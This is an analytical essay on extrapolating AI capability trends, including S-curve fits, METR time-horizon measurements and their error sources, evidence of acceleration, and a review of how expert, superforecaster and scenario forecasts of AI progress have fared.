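The quantity takes about 15 months to grow from 3% to 30% of its ceiling, and during that time its growth looks like an ordinary exponential. By the time a forecaster can see the curve bend, the quantity has less than two doublings left before it reaches the ceiling.

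The 30% threshold is a rule of thumb. If the errors are independent, averaging many measurements lets her spot the bend sooner. But she has to estimate the true exponential from the same data, so a gentle bend can look like a slightly slower exponential. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't matter, because it moves the whole curve without bending it. Growth can also stop without any bend, as it did when shipbuilders went about forty years without building anything larger than the *Great Eastern*.

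### Errors in fitted S-curves

A forecaster could fit a logistic curve to the data and read off the ceiling. To find out how well this works, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and tabulated the likely error in the ceiling for different amounts of noise and lengths of record. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the example of data that cover about half the curve, with an error of about 10% on each point. The estimated ceiling is then within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence.

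That is a good result, but it requires fairly precise data covering half the curve and a quantity that grows logistically. Nobody knows whether AI's abilities meet any of these conditions. METR doesn't fit a logistic trend to its time horizons because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It points out that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

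Modis also warns that programs that fit S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noise makes this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Someone who fits an S-curve to AI progress and finds an imminent plateau should therefore first suspect that the fit has put the ceiling too low.

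### Choosing which quantity to extend

Better data wouldn't settle which quantity to fit a curve to, and Modis's Microsoft example shows that this choice can change the forecast. When he fitted an S-curve to the company's quarterly revenue, the forecast was that revenue would level off and stay high. Fitting the curve to cumulative revenue since the company's founding instead implied that quarterly revenue would rise and then fall. In 2007 he favored the second forecast unless Microsoft changed so much that it was effectively a different company. Its yearly revenue has since grown several times over.

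The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of this problem in 1955. Suppose we call an object "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, such as the start of 2031, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well. But if we extend "green", we expect emeralds first examined in 2031 to be green, and if we extend "grue", we expect them to be blue.

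Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which terms need a date depends on the words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". He proposed that we extend the terms people have already used in many successful predictions. This favors "green", but it offers little help with METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced less than two years ago.

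The time horizon has a similar problem. METR (2026) admits that the wider population of tasks behind its test suite is not very well defined, so reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends. For example, all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. METR could extend the suite with long solitary tasks or with long collaborative ones. Both versions would be consistent with METR's measurements on short tasks, but an AI might have a horizon of a year on one and a week on the other.

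A small change in the quantity being extrapolated can greatly change the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) sometimes extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI, to estimate when it will reach about 20. They think that at that level an AI company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If uplift keeps growing at that exponential rate, it reaches 20 about ten months later. If instead uplift minus one grows exponentially, as Lifland and colleagues assume, uplift reaches 20 in about five months. They distrust the surveys and use a slower rate, so these figures are not their forecast.

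Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. Forecasters can often find such reasons for preferring one quantity to another, but the reasons come from their understanding of the process, not from the trend.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR gives each model several attempts at each task and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

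*chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. METR also reports a shorter 80% horizon, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon if *β* is 0.6. This curve is also logistic, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress over time has a ceiling.

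A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in METR's original series. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first paper put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole record up to 2025, but about every three months for models since 2024. The choice of tasks affects this apparent acceleration. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) mention the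 revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as one reason two of them cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

The figures in the next table come from METR for models up to Claude Opus 4.5, from Cotra for Opus 4.6, and from the news site Tokenfeed for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
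|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
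| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

The intervals widened in 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and in March 2026 it had no tasks longer than 30 hours. According to Understanding AI, METR's staff warned people not to trust the Opus 4.6 result too much, and one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy it was. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, which put the best models' horizons at about a work week. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities as "getting harder to measure".

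### What could be wrong with the horizons

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its choices affect its horizon estimates. The choice of tasks matters most and can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks.

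Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a better record can lower a model's horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so removing them makes it steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

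The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that one person's time on a task has an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the task's true length. Exceptionally long times are more likely to be overestimates, which probably makes the top models' horizons too high. One rough correction lowers those horizons by 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

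Most of these errors move the line up or down without changing its slope much. One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the lengths of long and short tasks aren't comparable, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

These errors limit what the series can show about a ceiling. If the newest horizon of about 40 hours could be wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster might not notice that it was only half of what the exponential predicts. By the formula above, the ceiling would then be 80 hours. So the trend is evidence against a ceiling below about two work weeks, but it is little evidence about whether AI will manage year-long tasks of 2,000 hours.

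To answer that, she needs a prior for the ceiling. Suppose she starts by thinking the ceiling is between one hour and a million hours, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The chance that it is below 2,000 hours is then 55%. Excluding everything below 80 hours lowers this to 34%. If her original range had stopped at 100,000 hours, she would end up at 45%. The data have changed her estimate, but it still depends heavily on a range she more or less made up.

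### Epoch AI's evidence of faster progress

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a similar but smaller change in METR's series, where growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. This was around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering.

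Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures: the index, METR's horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is a better test than checking which curve best fits the whole record, since a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

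Three of the four measures had accelerated. On those three, the best forecasts came from drawing separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Nobody could have found this break in the growth rate by extending the trend from before 2024.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup companies haven't been training for. Its record from before reasoning models is also only about a year long, so Epoch could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, so companies can easily use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to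 other work.

If the acceleration came from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, growth may slow again once they can't move much more. If reasoning models also help researchers build the next models, the acceleration could continue. Epoch's best-fitting lines show one change of speed followed by steady growth, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

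### Exponential, faster or levelling off

METR argues for an exponential because it fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. However, that comparison includes only about the first six months of reasoning models.

One argument for faster growth is that the skills needed for long tasks carry over to longer ones. A person who can plan a month's work, notice mistakes and recover from them can probably manage a year's work too. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Another argument is that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon will have become infinite, which exponential growth can't achieve in finite time. The opposing argument is that very long tasks require things that short ones don't, such as learning on the job over many months. Lifland and colleagues, who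 expect some acceleration, call this disagreement a huge weakness of forecasts that use the time horizon, because it can lead to vastly different predictions. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

The table compares a plain exponential with three alternatives to show how long the dispute could last. All four start from a horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026 and a current doubling time of 3.6 months. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other two are logistic curves with different ceilings.

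| Growth | Horizon in late May 2027 | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Arrival of year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 133 hours | 760 hours | spring 2028 |
| Exponential | 127 hours | 490 hours | mid-2028 |
| Ceiling of 4,000 hours | 124 hours | 440 hours | late 2028 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 117 hours | 340 hours | never |

After six months, the highest forecast is only 14% above the lowest. Even at the end of 2027 they differ by a factor of 2.3, less than the width of any model's confidence interval in METR's series above. A result close to the exponential would therefore give a likelihood ratio near one between most of these forecasts. Yet their long-run outcomes differ greatly. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to only 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029. With the lowest ceiling, AI never completes half of the year-long tasks.

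People who expect the exponential to continue can say that nobody has found a slowdown. People who expect acceleration can point to the change in 2024. People who expect growth to level off can answer that neither observation is evidence against a limit a few doublings away. All three are right about the data, so their disagreement is about what might cause growth to speed up or stop.

### Limits on inputs

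Evidence about what causes a trend can show that it has a limit long before the trend slows. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. In less than eleven years it would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Spending growth has to slow well before then, even if it has been perfectly steady so far.

Growth in AI's inputs doesn't seem about to hit a limit. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and judged that companies could probably get past each potential bottleneck. This supports a trend forecast for the rest of the decade, provided investors keep paying for the growth, but not for later decades.

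Scott Alexander is less confident. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from around 2028. Companies could partly make up for it with better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. But if researchers need a lot of computing power to find those algorithms, he thinks the shortage could slow AI more than he expects. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) adds that some algorithms may be useful only in larger models, in which case algorithmic progress would slow when models stopped growing. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later. METR found no such bottleneck so far when it assessed Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

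Ideas may also get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept hiring. A trend can therefore stay straight while ideas get much harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. If the same is happening in AI, progress will slow when companies can no longer expand their research, unless AI systems can supply the extra effort.

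### Limits on ability

An AI could stop improving at some kinds of work even with all the computing power it needs. Alexander thinks AI might need an ability to keep learning and remembering that its current notes and scratchpads can't provide. He also suggests that progress could be harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, though he observes that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. Both games have clear winners, so they are better evidence about mathematics than about running a company.

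AI's weakness in judgement is the best current evidence for a limit of this kind. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff didn't find useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A sceptic can take this as evidence that training on checkable answers doesn't produce good judgement. Someone who expects rapid progress can reply that models were once equally bad at programming. A single set of results can't settle this, because both a ceiling and a slow start produce low scores. Repeated tests on the same tasks would help, since scores should stop rising under a ceiling. A lack of acceleration isn't enough to show a ceiling, since progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate with reasoning models but didn't stop either.

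Faulty tests can also create a false ceiling. If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, even a perfect model scores 98%. METR points out that it would then estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero, however capable the models were.

### Limits on economic effect

AI's abilities and its effect on the economy could level off at different times. Alexander distinguishes between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was invaluable. He expects AI to spread faster because its early growth has been faster and it can help install itself. He thinks it could take longer mainly because of regulation.

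Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important limits are in the organisations that have to adopt AI, so they see a straight line on METR's chart as no reason to expect rapid economic change. The AI Futures Project pays more attention to revenue. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Anthropic's total annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. This is good evidence that customers find AI useful, and it counts against the idea that adoption is always slow.

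If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion, it would reach $100 trillion in four years. Unless AI makes the world economy many times larger by 2030, that growth has to slow sharply. A forecaster can know this even though there is no sign of it in the revenue figures. The slowdown wouldn't show that AI had stopped improving, since customers can reach the limit of what they can spend while the models are still getting better.

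## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have been publishing numerical predictions about AI for about ten years, and many of these can now be checked against what happened. Most forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Their forecasts about jobs and economic growth were more accurate, and usually predicted little change.

### The tournament of 2022

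In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts had been unusually accurate. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

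By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
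| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The superforecasters tended to expect less progress, which helped them on green technology, where both groups were much too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

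Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

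This result covers every topic in the tournament, so it doesn't show that a no-change forecast works for AI. On the four questions in the table, forecasting no change would have been a bad mistake.

### Earlier forecasts

Researchers' earlier predictions were not consistently too slow. In 2016, Grace asked 352 AI researchers for predictions about 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions "just right" overall. By then AI could write high-school essays but couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds.

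Forecasts of benchmark scores were worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in 2021. Professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts' forecasts were even lower, the opposite of the pattern in the 2022 tournament. So neither group has been reliably better at forecasting benchmarks.

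An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. But they had overestimated growth in computing power and in research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So their errors don't look like a general failure to imagine change.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the panel's first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Most forecasts were far more moderate than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

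Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked from the scores. The forecast was still bad, because the median expert had expected that score to take five years.

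In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR had tested an early version of that model in March, so an AI could already do roughly what the panel was forecasting for December.

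Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, but METR had already reported much faster growth for recent models. If the 80% horizon doubled every 89 days, METR's figure for models since 2024, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of 2026.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. To grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would double about every three years. Their forecasts therefore implied that growth would slow sharply after 2026, even though METR had found no sign of a slowdown. Some may have had a particular obstacle in mind, or they may just have given a round date that sounded reasonable.

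The panel's forecasts of AI's importance have risen somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a ten-point scale of technological importance that rates electricity 8 and farming 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. That date is easy to misread as the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%. If AGI is agreed to exist before 2100, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. The overall chance is therefore 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% around 2057.

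The panel's scenarios for 2030 require the same care. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreported the question, which asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would call progress rapid in 2030. A panellist who expected about a quarter to do so would answer 25%, however likely she thought rapid progress was.

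### Todd's scorecard and the surprise in mathematics

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared his forecasts with other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18.

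Todd also underestimated the pace of progress in his own largest misses. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast was too low partly because he had hedged between the slower trend in AI abilities before 2024 and the faster one since. He also says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because steady progress multiplies low scores.

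Growth near the top of a benchmark has to be measured in odds, since no score can exceed 100%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% during the survey period that ended in December 2025, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by 34. Another nine months at that rate gives 91%, close to the actual score. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 24% around the start of that period, and growth from 24% to 41% in a year gives only 55% nine months later. A forecaster who extended the trend could therefore have been nearly right or 39 points too low, depending on whether she started from 2% or 24%.

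Forecasters had no score to extrapolate for famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

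Few people foresaw this. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

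The 2054 median was badly wrong, and surveys like this one are also sensitive to wording. Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task could do every job, so the two dates should be much closer. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in the 2022 survey.

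Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The recent proofs are good evidence against a gap that large in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about work that is harder to check reliably, such as designing a useful safety test.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

A very different group did better in a survey at the start of 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters came through a newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

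| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
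| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter.

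Most people considered the forecasts in *AI 2027* extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the predicted pace. They put overall progress at about 65% of that pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months.

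The scenario greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. It had companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that level in October. AI also sped up research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because, as its writers later concluded, they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. Revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted. Todd adds that by September 2026 the largest AI company was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

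The overall grade is between 58% and 66% if the graders average by category, but 75% if they average all the individual predictions. Progress on METR's time horizon matched the model behind the scenario but reached only 66% of the pace on the writers' published graph, because the graph contained an error.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from removing older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too high. They considered public attention to AI their biggest numerical miss. They judged the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true.

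The writers' own median dates were later than the scenario's, so progress at 75% of its speed doesn't necessarily mean their beliefs were wrong. Kokotajlo uses that percentage to adjust his dates, which puts AI that can replace a company's programmers in mid-2027 if the pace holds. But a single percentage can't correct errors in how the scenario expects the pace to change. Its first year is mostly ordinary fast growth, while its later chapters depend on AI greatly accelerating research. A good match so far is therefore much stronger evidence for the first part than for the second.

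Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 show how much progress can differ between fields. For each of five kinds of work, she chose one task she thought there was an 80% chance AI would do and a harder one she gave 20%. She scored the predictions in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had beaten Pokémon games, but it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish. Cotra thought AI was clearly far from organising a wedding. Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

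Company leaders have recently been nearly right about language models, but their predictions about other kinds of AI have been much worse. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk had predicted that Teslas would be fully self-driving within about a year.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up well. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Longer-run forecasts are similarly cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 highly accurate forecasters, among others. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in typical government and private forecasts for the medium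 run.

The calm economy of 2026 is weak evidence for or against a radical break, because it could have been predicted both by a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy after 2028 and by one who expects the change to take decades.

### Four surprises or one

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to four results that happened, which counts heavily against them if the questions were independent. On that assumption, multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would happen, while the experts' probabilities give about one in 500. If we treat each group as one person, the evidence favors the experts by 65 to 1.

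However, the four questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on mathematics, exams and reading. At the other extreme, if any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The evidence would then favor the experts by only 3.7 to 1. A reader who started out trusting the two groups equally would end up between 79% and 98% in favor of the experts, and only on questions about AI benchmarks.

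Todd's scorecard has the same problem. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all rose during the same 18 months, partly because companies were training models on mathematics and code. The missed forecasts for these three measures therefore don't count as separate failures of judgement.

Organisers also choose questions whose answers seem uncertain, so forecasters look worse than they would on a random sample of questions. Benchmarks make good questions when models still do badly on them but might improve. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast of no change can be too low but never too high. Cotra chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she points out that this also makes them easier for AI. If more questions had been about tasks that are harder to specify, such as organising a wedding, forecasters would seem to have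 underestimated progress less over the last two years.

### How far to trust forecasters who rely on base rates

Superforecasters are good at starting from base rates, but their record on AI benchmarks is a reason to discount their forecasts about AI. The author's reply to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives three more reasons: their 2022 forecasts came before ChatGPT, they were very wrong about computing power, and they had earned their reputation on near-term political events. The first is no longer an excuse, since panellists who had seen three years of ChatGPT still forecast too little progress.

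But the record doesn't show that base rates are useless for AI. Extending a trend is also a forecast from past cases, and no individual in the tournament reliably beat trend extrapolation. The superforecasters seem to have erred by using a base rate for slow change when they had a record of fast change, though the same habit brought them closer to the truth on hydrogen.

Superforecasters also seem to be learning. By spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts, 2047 instead of 2050 for AGI and 2028 instead of 2030 for eight-hour tasks. The bias towards late dates seen in the 2022 tournament may have mostly gone, so moving every superforecaster's date earlier to correct for it may now be a mistake.

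By July 2026, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a general test of forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That makes good general forecasts much cheaper. But matching superforecasters on a general test doesn't show that AI can predict its own progress well, because superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly.

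We can't tell from these results whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero. This may be because predicting a test score three years ahead requires different skills from judging what superintelligence would do. Most of the 38 resolved questions also weren't about AI benchmarks, so they weren't a very good measure of who understands AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

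### What an underestimated trend says about a break

A forecast can be too low because growth has sped up, or because the forecaster expected slower growth than the existing trend. The second kind of error isn't evidence of a break in the trend.

A result above the panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026, for example, would be only weak evidence of acceleration. If the horizon doubles every four months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it will reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Suppose someone who expects this steady growth gives a 95% chance that the result will exceed 3.4 hours, and someone who expects faster growth gives 99%. A result above 3.4 hours would then favor acceleration by a ratio of only 1.04. If the first person gave a 10% chance of a result above 12 hours and the second gave 30%, such a result would favor acceleration by 3 to 1.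 A fair test would compare the result with the best trend forecast available at the time, because the panel's median was already too low.

Much of the apparent acceleration in AI revenue in 2025 came from a small, fast-growing company becoming a large part of the total, so revenue passes this stricter test less clearly than it first seems to. Epoch AI found that many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple that year, but it grew almost fivefold. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion. Tripling the total gives $19.2 billion. Tripling OpenAI's and multiplying Anthropic's by ten, in line with its earlier growth, gives $25.5 billion, which is much closer to the actual $30.4 billion.

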